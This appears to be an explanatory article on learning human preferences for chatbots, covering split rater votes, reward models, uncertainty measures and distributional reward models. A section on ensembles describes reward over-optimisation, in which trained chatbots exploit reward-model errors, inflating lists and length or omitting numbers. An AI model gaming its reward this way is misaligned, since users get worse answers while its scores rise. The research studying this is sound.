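# Telling value disagreement apart from model ignorance when learning human preferences

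## What a split vote can mean

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. Developers of AI chatbots rely on it heavily. They show human raters two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and then train the chatbot to produce answers more like the chosen ones, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters often disagree, and a model trained on their conflicting choices may estimate a chance close to 50% that a person prefers the first answer. The same estimate can mean that people are divided or that the model had too little data to do better.

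MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four raters on each, includes a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer discusses factors to consider in 356 words, while the other is 53 words long and leaves the choice to personal taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of a split vote, a comparison on which raters chose different answers. If the four raters divided two against two, the split could have several quite different causes.

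A split vote can mean that the raters want different things. For example, two may prefer a thorough answer and two a short one, and explaining the task further would not make them agree. This is a mild case of value disagreement, a difference in what people want or think is right that remains even when they understand the question the same way. A more serious case in MultiPref is a prompt asking for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one answer rejects the idea and the other offers methods.

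Or some raters could not rank the answers at all. A person can find neither option better without finding them equally good, which philosophers call incomparability. Under a forced choice, a question format with no "tie" or "cannot say", that person still has to pick one. (MultiPref does allow ties. Many datasets do not.)

Raters can also disagree because they read the prompt differently. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, has three to five raters for each pair of answers. In one example, a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to the database software PostgreSQL. One answer describes itself in the first person as robust and scalable. The other prints a database command prompt and waits for input. Each answer fits a reasonable reading of the request, so two raters who want exactly the same thing from a chatbot could still disagree about what the user meant.

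A vote can also split because a rater hurries, misreads, or misses a mistake. Another HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and one answer offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics could easily miss the error.

Four raters is also a small sample. If 80% of all potential raters preferred the short necklace answer, four chosen at random would still split evenly about 15% of the time.

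Zhang and colleagues read samples of split votes from both datasets and sorted them under ten causes, allowing several per comparison. Length was the most common cause, appearing in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in an answer in 14% and 24%. These figures are rough because the sorters had to infer from the texts why raters had differed, and they agreed only moderately on fresh samples of 50 comparisons per dataset (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The scheme also has no category for raters who could not rank the options or for splits that arose by chance.

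*Beyond Consensus* (2026) proposes another way to sort the causes, by where the variation comes in: the data (an ambiguous text), the task (a confusing interface) or the rater (background, preferences, mistakes). It also separates systematic variation from random variation, because only systematic variation has a structure that a model can learn. A single vote for the shorter answer could come from a taste for short answers, which is systematic, or from a stray click, which is random.

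### How choices become scores

In the standard procedure the votes first go into a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. The link between these scores and the votes is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the probability depends only on their difference. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes training as adjusting the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is done by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the dataset. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to push the chatbot toward answers with high scores.

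In the necklace comparison, taken on its own, the two votes each way pull the scores equally in opposite directions, so the best-fit difference is zero. A three-to-one vote would give a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. This holds only if the training data keep all four votes, either as separate examples or as a soft label (the share of raters who chose an answer). According to Zhang and colleagues, standard practice is to keep only the majority's choice. A three-to-one vote is then recorded the same way as a unanimous one, and a two-to-two vote has no majority to keep.

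A real reward model scores every prompt with the same parameters, so the difference it predicts between the necklace answers also depends on thousands of other votes about long and short answers. It can therefore predict a near-zero difference on a prompt that no rater has judged.

A Bradley-Terry model can fit a difference of zero between two answers for two very different populations. In one, nobody cares which answer they get, so everyone picks at random and the votes split evenly. In the other, half the people would rate the long answer 3 points above the short one, and half would rate it 3 points below. The first group chooses the long answer 95% of the time and the second group 5% of the time, so it again gets 50% of the votes.

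The same thing happens when the vote is unevenly split. If 80% of people favour an answer by 3 points and 20% oppose it by 3 points, it wins 77% of the votes, just as it would if everyone favoured it by 1.2 points. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shrinking of the margin, in which the model accounts for disagreement by moving the two scores closer together because it has no other quantity to adjust.

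Some populations do seem to be strongly divided. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines two datasets with repeated human judgements and finds that disagreeing judgements often form clusters or opposite poles rather than varying slightly around an average.

The data don't record how strongly people feel, and this can reverse a ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, but for a minority the information matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 units. The average user gains 3.2 units, yet 80% of the votes go against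 mentioning the grant, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything, like family income here, that affects the votes but is missing from the reward model's input. Random variation in one person's judgement is hidden context, and so is the rater's identity when a developer pools votes anonymously. They prove that with hidden context, no fixed learning rule can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even from unlimited comparisons. This is a worst-case result, and they also show that ordinary preference learning recovers this ranking when the hidden variation is of the same kind for every answer.

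One obvious repair is a distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of scores for each answer in place of a single score. In the version that Fang and colleagues study, each answer has a mean r and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the two means are equal this is 0.5 whatever the spreads are, so an even vote on a pair carries no direct information about how divided people are over it. Any such information has to come from other comparisons, and even those leave the scale open. Double every mean and every spread, and all the predicted votes stay the same.

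### Two kinds of uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers use the standard terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty to distinguish a divided population from a lack of data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces them with two guesses, whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a 50% chance in both cases. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it, while the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because nothing available before the toss would.

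Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, and uncertainty about the Swahili word is epistemic. In preference data, aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when the distribution of human answers is fully known. If half of all people prefer the short answer, a forecaster who knows this still gives the next rater a 50% chance of choosing it. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's uncertainty about that distribution, and more data of the right sort should reduce it.

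Only one explanation for the two-against-two vote, chance in a small sample, is epistemic in this sense. Different values, unrankable options, a prompt with two readings and careless clicking could all persist with a million raters. The share of votes for each option would settle at some figure, but the next vote would stay unpredictable. These four explanations are all aleatoric, so even a method that separated the two uncertainties perfectly would leave value disagreement mixed up with error. Discussions of "disagreement versus ignorance" often omit this point.

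The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what information the model has. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the inputs, and count everything else as epistemic. If a share p of the population votes for an option, that variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. But they add that a die roll, a textbook case of randomness, would be predictable if someone could measure the die's starting position and every rotation.

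Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding inputs to a model tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty. The same applies to preferences. Suppose the necklace vote divides cleanly between people who like long answers and people who like short ones. A model that receives only the prompt and the two answers can't tell which group a rater belongs to, so the even split is irreducible. If the model also receives each rater's past choices, most of the aleatoric uncertainty may disappear. Some epistemic uncertainty replaces it, because the model needs more data to learn how past choices bear on new ones.

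*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) therefore calls the division "a modeling convention" rather than a property of the data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) offers a proof that two categories are too few.

Convention or not, there is a common way to compute it. A developer trains an ensemble, several models for the same task that differ in their random starting point or in the sample of data they receive. Where the members' predictions differ, the data have presumably failed to pin down the answer. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p it is

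H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which runs from 0 bits, when the outcome is certain, to 1 bit at p = 0.5. If M members predict p₁ to p_M, and their average is p̄, then

H(p̄) = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M) + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The average entropy of the members represents the aleatoric part. Each member is a definite hypothesis about how people vote, and its entropy is the unpredictability that would remain if that hypothesis were true. The mutual information is the remainder and represents the epistemic part. It measures how much one more vote would reveal, on average, about which member is right.

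Three ensembles that all average 0.5 come out like this:

| Predictions of the members | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 0.7, half 0.3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

In the first ensemble, every member predicts an even split, and another vote would not favour any of them. In the last, every member is confident, and half of them must be badly wrong. A single vote for the long answer would raise the weight on the members that predict 0.95 from one half to 95%. The averaged prediction of 0.5 is not enough to distinguish these cases, which is the reason for running an ensemble.

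*RewardUQ* states the assumption behind this arithmetic for Bradley-Terry reward models. The underlying scores are fixed, and all the aleatoric uncertainty comes from the random draw that turns a score difference into a vote. The calculation therefore treats a deep division between two groups of people as noise around one shared score. The total uncertainty may still be correct, but calling the division noise is an assumption of the model, not a finding about people.

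### Four votes and four hundred

Sample size is the easiest of these causes to isolate. The two-against-two vote and a vote of 200 against 200 both give a best estimate of 0.5 for the population share, but the larger vote gives a more precise estimate. Under a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the true share has a 95% probability of being between about 0.15 and 0.85 after four votes, and between about 0.45 and 0.55 after 400.

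So the small vote is compatible with a near-consensus in either direction, while the large one all but rules that out. The total entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but its epistemic part falls from 0.28 bits with no votes to 0.11 after four and about 0.002 after four hundred. It is only 0.11 bits after four votes, despite the wide interval, because most of the shares in that interval, say from 0.3 to 0.7, would leave the next vote hard to predict even if the share were known.

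Preference datasets look much more like the small vote. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have three to five raters per comparison, which is far too few to estimate the population share closely from any single comparison. A reward model can do better only by pooling similar comparisons. It may pool the wrong ones, and this further source of ignorance doesn't show up in the vote count for a given pair.

Votes show how people divide when they have to choose, but collecting more of them doesn't show why. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an even split in anonymous forced choices has three possible explanations. Every rater might be answering at random, half might firmly prefer one option and half the other, or none might have a preference that the format allowed them to express. All three fit the result equally well however many votes are collected, so telling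 them apart requires other evidence.

Researchers disagree about what a split vote means. Some treat split votes as mostly error around a single shared ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), for instance, fits one reward model for everybody and lets raters differ in how rational their choices are. Zhang and colleagues take most splits as a sign that people want different things. Others expect a trained model to separate disagreement from ignorance, usually through a predicted spread of scores or an ensemble. Saravanan and colleagues focus on the format of the question, and another view is that even one person cannot rank some pairs of options. These positions differ on whether separate scores for disagreement and ignorance measure different things, whether people keep their answers when asked again or after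 a discussion, and whether the cause of a split should change what a system does.

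## The view that split votes are mostly error

In many comparisons, one answer is better, and a careful, informed rater would pick it. But real raters get tired, skim long answers, misread prompts and miss factual mistakes. On this view, the votes reflect a single underlying ranking, and they split mostly because of rater error.

Noise of this kind is fairly easy to remove. Suppose each rater picks the better answer 75% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. A majority of three raters is then right 84% of the time, a majority of five 90%, and a majority of nine 95%. Even single votes preserve the ranking if there are enough of them. If a quarter of all votes flip at random, the margins shrink but the same answers stay ahead, so an answer that would have won 90% of the votes wins 70%, and one that would have won 60% wins 55%.

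There is also a practical argument for treating split votes as error. With one label per comparison, a developer can train a reward model on a clear target and check the model by counting how often it picks the labelled answer on new pairs. Checking a predicted 60–40 split on a particular pair takes many votes on that pair, and few datasets have them.

The arithmetic holds only if raters are right more often than wrong and their mistakes are unrelated. If an error is so plausible that only 40% of raters notice it, a majority vote among five raters picks the better answer 32% of the time, and a vote among nine only 27%.

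### From votes to labels

Developers who keep only the majority's choice have to drop ties or break them at random, and they count a careless rater as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates the raters' error rates and the correct labels together. It can start from the majority labels, measure how often each rater matches them, give the better-matching raters more weight, recompute the labels, and repeat until the labels stop changing. With two equally likely labels and independent errors, the right weight for a rater with accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)). One rater who is right 95% of the time (weight 2.94) outvotes two who are each right 80% of the time (combined weight 2.77).

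MACE, a later method of the same type, treats each vote as either the true label or "spam", an answer given without regard to the item. It estimates how often each rater spams. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) point out in *NUTMEG* that all these methods count any departure from the consensus as a mistake.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, by Liu, Lu and Sun, builds rater reliability into the reward model itself. Each rater gets a factor σ that multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula:

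P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−σ(r_A − r_B))

The scores r are the same for all raters. When answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, a rater with σ = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, a rater with σ = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and a rater with σ = 0 picks at random. A negative σ describes a rater who tends to choose the worse answer. σ is a weighted sum of facts about the rater, such as age and education, and training alternates between adjusting these weights and adjusting the scores. Doubling every σ and halving every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the method fixes the weight of one fact in advance.

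Liu, Lu and Sun fitted this model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 raters in 75 countries. They call σ "rationality". Relative to a baseline group, it was 0.283 higher for raters aged 55 to 64, 0.158 higher for those in the United States and 0.035 lower for those whose religion fell under "other". It was only 0.009 higher for fluent English speakers, though fluency is more obviously related to competence. All of these effects were statistically significant, but it is unclear what they mean. The model has one set of scores for everybody, so it can only represent a group's different tastes as a different σ. Older raters may have been more careful, or their tastes may have been closer to the shared scores.

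The method also gives a confidence interval for each score. When the reward model picked one of many answers written by a chatbot, choosing by the lower end of the interval beat choosing by the score in 17 of 20 comparisons. The gains were mostly a few per cent or less, and another reward model judged the results, so this is modest evidence that the intervals are useful.

### What remains uncertain

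If one ranking lies behind the votes, the only uncertainty in a reward model is about where each answer stands in that ranking. *RewardUQ*, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula to account for the randomness of votes, concludes in an appendix that reward models are "free of aleatoric uncertainty and only contain epistemic uncertainty". The appendix also describes distributional reward models as an alternative, but the study adopts the standard assumption because it is more common.

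The study compares four ways of measuring this ignorance. Each produces a score and a margin of error for every answer:

| Method | Source of the margin of error |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Spread of 20 small networks on top of one fixed language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | Spread of 8 versions of the language model, each with its own small set of trained changes |
| Dropout | Spread of 20 runs of one model, each with random parts switched off |
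| Bayesian linear head | How well the training comparisons cover the features of the answer |

The last of these shows that the approach can leave out disagreement entirely. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the margin of error depends on which pairs of answers the raters saw and how many votes they cast, but not on how they voted. A unanimous vote and an even split therefore reduce the uncertainty by the same amount.

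The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. Some started from Qwen 3, a family of general language models, and others from Skywork reward models, which had already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The test was RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with one answer in each marked as better. A prediction counted as confident if the two answers' intervals did not overlap. The main score rewarded confidence in correct predictions and penalised confidence in wrong ones.

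The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback, one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the language model fixed improved a lot when they started from Skywork, but did worse than the other two when they started from Qwen 3. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

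Calibration was similar across the methods. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% chance of being preferred are preferred about 70% of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was typically below 10 percentage points. The intervals were also reliable, apart from a few failures such as a sharp rise in error for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

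These results can help someone choose a method, but they can't test the assumption behind all four methods. RewardBench marks one answer in each pair as better, so overlapping intervals look the same whether they reflect a divided public or missing data. The study also did not include training chatbots with these reward models, so it doesn't show whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better chatbots.

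### Ensembles as a guard against over-optimisation

Developers wanted to measure a reward model's ignorance mainly because of over-optimisation. A chatbot trained against a reward model for long enough learns to produce answers that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. The score keeps rising while the real quality falls. An ensemble of reward models offers a possible warning, since its members may score such answers differently.

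Reward models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the raters. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan describes training ten reward models independently on the same preference dataset and having them score an ordinary question and answer about Superman. Their scores differed considerably, and the same happened across a large test set. He suggests random variation in training and too few comparisons as possible reasons, though he also doubts whether people have a scoring function in their heads at all.

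In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used the gold model to label the training pairs for ensembles of five smaller models and later to evaluate the results. Human raters typically agree 60–75% of the time, so the researchers imitated disagreement by flipping 25% of the labels. They compared combining the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for variance.

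In one test, the chatbot wrote up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and the reward model picked one. Ensembles improved the gold score of the chosen answer by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, but the two more cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which made the chatbot noticeably worse.

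In this experiment the error view is true by construction, because every label came from one gold ranking and all the disagreement came from random flips.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human votes for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random seed, and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on the answers of a chatbot that had trained against one of them. Ensembles helped, especially when their members came from different language models. On a task of summarising online posts, the summaries picked by such an ensemble beat those of the starting model on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one language model and 85.3% for a single reward model. (A larger reward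 model did the judging.)

But some faults went undetected because the ensemble members had learned the same mistaken associations from the same data, and so agreed with one another. About 8% of the answers in a chat assistant's preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be false.

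Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs in which the members share one language model and differ only in their final layers or in small adapters, and others that average the parameters of several models into one. None of this work deals with errors that the members share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why the problem is so stubborn. If J models have errors of variance σ² (here the usual symbol for variance, not the rater's factor above) and average correlation ρ, the variance of their averaged error is

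σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging five models with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance to 60% of a single model's, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. In one test, four real evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

They also prove that disagreement between models can't reveal an error that all of them share. If an answer were one point worse and every model overrated it by one more point, the scores would be the same, and so would the disagreement. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a mathematical answer that someone can check. The same argument applies to a panel of raters who share a misconception.

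### How much error a second look finds

None of this shows how many human disagreements are mistakes. One way to find out is to ask the raters, as Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did in *VARIERR NLI*. Four raters labelled 500 pairs of short texts by whether the second text follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They could choose more than one label for each pair, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without being told who had written each one.

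One item pairs the statement that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One rater judged that the second statement follows from the first, one that it contradicts the first, and two that the first leaves the question open. On review, the raters who had chosen "follows" and "contradicts" both rejected their own explanations, which left only "open".

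On 188 of the 500 items (38%), at least one rater rejected one of their own explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error only if every rater who had chosen it for that item rejected their own reason for it. By this strict rule, 129 of 878 labels (about 15%) were errors. When the researchers removed the explanations that raters had written and later rejected, agreement between the raters rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.69 when they kept only explanations that at least two of the other three raters accepted.

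The review found a good deal of error in what had looked like legitimate variation, but much of the variation remained. The average item had 1.76 different labels before the review and 1.50 after it. If all the variation had been error, the average would have fallen close to one. Even the stricter check by the other raters left 1.28. The 15% does not carry over directly to preference data, because earlier raters had disagreed on these items and the task has firmer rules than choosing between two chatbot answers. Some raters may also have rejected labels because they changed their minds after reading other people's reasons.

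Finding the errors without a second round was hard. The researchers scored several methods on how well they ranked the erroneous labels first, on a scale where a random ordering scores 15 and a perfect one 100. GPT-4, which could read the explanations, scored 31, and ranking by the other raters' judgements scored 47. The best method, which scored 50, counted how many raters had chosen each label and broke ties by how readily a small language model learned it.

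### What happens to minorities

The main objection to this view is that averaging removes minority preferences along with mistakes. Suppose 20% of raters sincerely and consistently prefer the answer that the other 80% reject. A majority vote of five randomly chosen raters favours their answer only about 6% of the time. Methods that weight raters by reliability can make this worse, because someone who regularly departs from the consensus looks unreliable and loses weight on every question.

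A defender of the view can reply that the mistake is assuming one correct answer for everybody, and that correcting errors within each group is still worthwhile. Random votes are a particular problem for small groups because they can easily obscure the group's few real votes. Ivey and colleagues put this reply into practice with NUTMEG, a model that keeps MACE's distinction between true labels and spam but allows a separate true label for each group of raters, such as women and men. In this model, an attentive rater gives their own group's label. The model estimates each group's labels and each rater's reliability together.

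They first tested NUTMEG on simulated data with known right answers. The data had 150 raters, split 80% to 20% between two groups, and five votes on each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, the older methods recovered a smaller share of the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them and remained accurate for the majority. Its estimates of rater reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

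Learning a small group's labels accurately still takes many votes per item. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five votes per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its labels, but at 10% even 15 votes were too few. With a 10% minority, five randomly chosen raters include nobody from it 59% of the time.

The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouped the raters by gender, age, race or education, and trained models to predict how each group's votes would split. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted new raters' votes better than models trained on majority labels, MACE labels or the raw votes. The politeness result supports the reply, because removing apparent errors helped even when the aim was to predict disagreement.

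For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than the others. The researchers read the examples and found most of them highly subjective. Some raters, for instance, found an encouraging remark offensive because it contained vulgar language, and others excused an unkind remark because they took it as sarcasm. People of the same age, gender, race and education can disagree in these ways, and a model that allows only one true label per group has to treat one side's labels as spam.

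## The view that split votes show what different people want

Other researchers think votes usually split because people want different things, so they treat a 60–40 vote as a measurement of how preferences divide in the population. They argue that a reward model should learn both numbers, and that a developer who discards the 40% as mistakes loses part of what the raters expressed.

Much of the evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences*, for which Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Earlier releases had contained only combined labels. MultiPref's raters compared two answers and marked one as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. The researchers counted a comparison as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a significant preference. HelpSteer2's raters instead scored each answer from 1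 to 5, and the researchers treated a one-point gap between scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

By these rules, 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons counted as diverging. The split was sharper in 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, where some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

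These rates alone don't show that people want different things. If every comparison had one better answer, and each of four raters independently missed it 12% of the time, the raters would still split on about 40% of comparisons. The case for real differences in what people want therefore depends on what the raters split over.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
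| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| The chatbot's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement on one comparison can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than rater error.

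Little of this disagreement is moral. Safety and refusals raise moral questions, but they are common only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests. Even there, raters who judged harmlessness separately agreed completely on 87% of comparisons, according to *Diffusion Reward Models*, probably because most of the answers were harmless.

Disagreements over length, formatting and aesthetic taste matter less, but they still reflect differences in what people want. With underspecified prompts, however, raters who want the same thing can split. This may also explain some splits over length and complexity, because the raters are judging answers to prompts that other people wrote. One MultiPref user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and asked for an explanation. A rater who picks the simpler answer may like simple explanations, or may think that this user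 needs one.

The sorting also lacks a comparison group, because Zhang and colleagues looked for causes only in diverging comparisons. Two chatbot answers nearly always differ in length, and unanimous comparisons might show the same differences just as often. The table is good evidence that raters had something other than errors to disagree about, but weaker evidence that length caused 38% of the splits.

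### Reward models and AI judges mostly miss the splits

If divided votes reflect real differences, a reward model should at least predict smaller score gaps where people are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained several ordinary reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new comparisons. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 where they agreed on a tie, and 1.34 where they had strong preferences in both directions. Its predicted gap for divided comparisons was therefore closer to the gap for clear wins than to the gap for ties.

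The researchers then tested how well a small gap identifies the sharply divided comparisons. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divided comparison gets a higher "divisiveness" score than a randomly chosen comparison of any other kind. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary reward models, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice made no consistent difference. The scores may have fallen below 0.5 because the smallest gaps tend to occur where raters agree on a tie.

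Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. Developers often evaluate a chatbot by asking another language model to pick the better of two answers. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a winner in 73% of the MultiPref comparisons where raters agreed on the better answer, 76% of those where they were sharply divided, and 43% of those they agreed were ties.

The judge also had consistent leanings. When one answer complied with a request and the other refused, and raters were split, it chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Among refusals, it preferred those that suggested professional help to those that plainly said the model could not comply. On ambiguous prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked the user to clarify, though both approaches are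 reasonable. A developer who tunes a chatbot to do well with such a judge ends up adopting the judge's leanings on questions that divide people.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily help models predict disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) reports that training language models to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made them significantly worse at predicting disagreement when human judgements varied a lot. The models were better at predicting the majority's label than the proportion of raters who disagreed. Newer models may behave differently.

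### Why ordinary training amounts to a Borda count

When people want different things, an ordinary reward model still has to put all answers in one order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it orders them by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of the vote against the other options.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C unanimously.

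| Answer | Share against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.6 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.7 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.2 |

B comes first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. The reason is that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores must reproduce each answer's total number of wins. For every answer a,

sum over b of 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)) = sum over b of the share of votes for a against b

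The sum on the left is higher for an answer with a higher score, so the answer with the most wins overall gets the highest score. In the example, the best fit places B 0.31 points above A and A 1.24 points above C. The reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but B gets 40% of the votes between the two.

The outcome also depends on which other answers are in the data. Without C, A would score higher than B. The 60% could also make A win by pretending to like B least, which would lower B's count to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

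They also describe an answer's Borda count as the average of its percentile in each person's own ranking. If a student ranks the Pell Grant answer first, it counts the same whether the student badly needs the grant or only slightly prefers to hear about it. This keeps a few people with extreme preferences from dominating, but it gives too little weight to a minority in great need.

The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that every answer's score can vary freely, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points to another difference from voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can write an enormous range of answers, and the model producing them changes as developers collect data.

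### Predicting a spread for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is distributional preference learning, which predicts how an answer's value varies across people. One version gives each answer a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. The other, the mean-and-variance model, gives each answer a mean r and a standard deviation s, and predicts votes from the gap between two answers' means relative to their combined spread.

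A single comparison can't separate a high mean from a wide spread, but several comparisons can. Take two reference answers with a spread of 1, a weak one with a mean of 0 and a strong one with a mean of 4. Two new answers get the same share of votes against the weak reference:

| New answer | Mean | Spread | Votes against the weak answer | Votes against the strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial | 0.9 | 1 | 74% | 1% |
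| Divisive | 2 | 3 | 74% | 26% |

One sign of a divisive answer is that it sometimes beats a much better one. Its supporters like it a great deal, although its opponents would choose almost anything else.

However, these percentages don't determine the scale. Multiplying every mean and every spread by 10 leaves them all unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every mean. Votes can show that one answer has three times the spread of another, but not whether either spread is large in absolute terms.

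Some summaries avoid this problem. To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

Rescaling affects the numerator and denominator equally. A ratio near 1 means that the text of the answers accounts for most of the variation in value, and a low ratio means that something missing from the data accounts for much of it.

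The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons. It fell to 0.53 when they combined the two sets without labeling which was which, and this drop indicated that information was missing.

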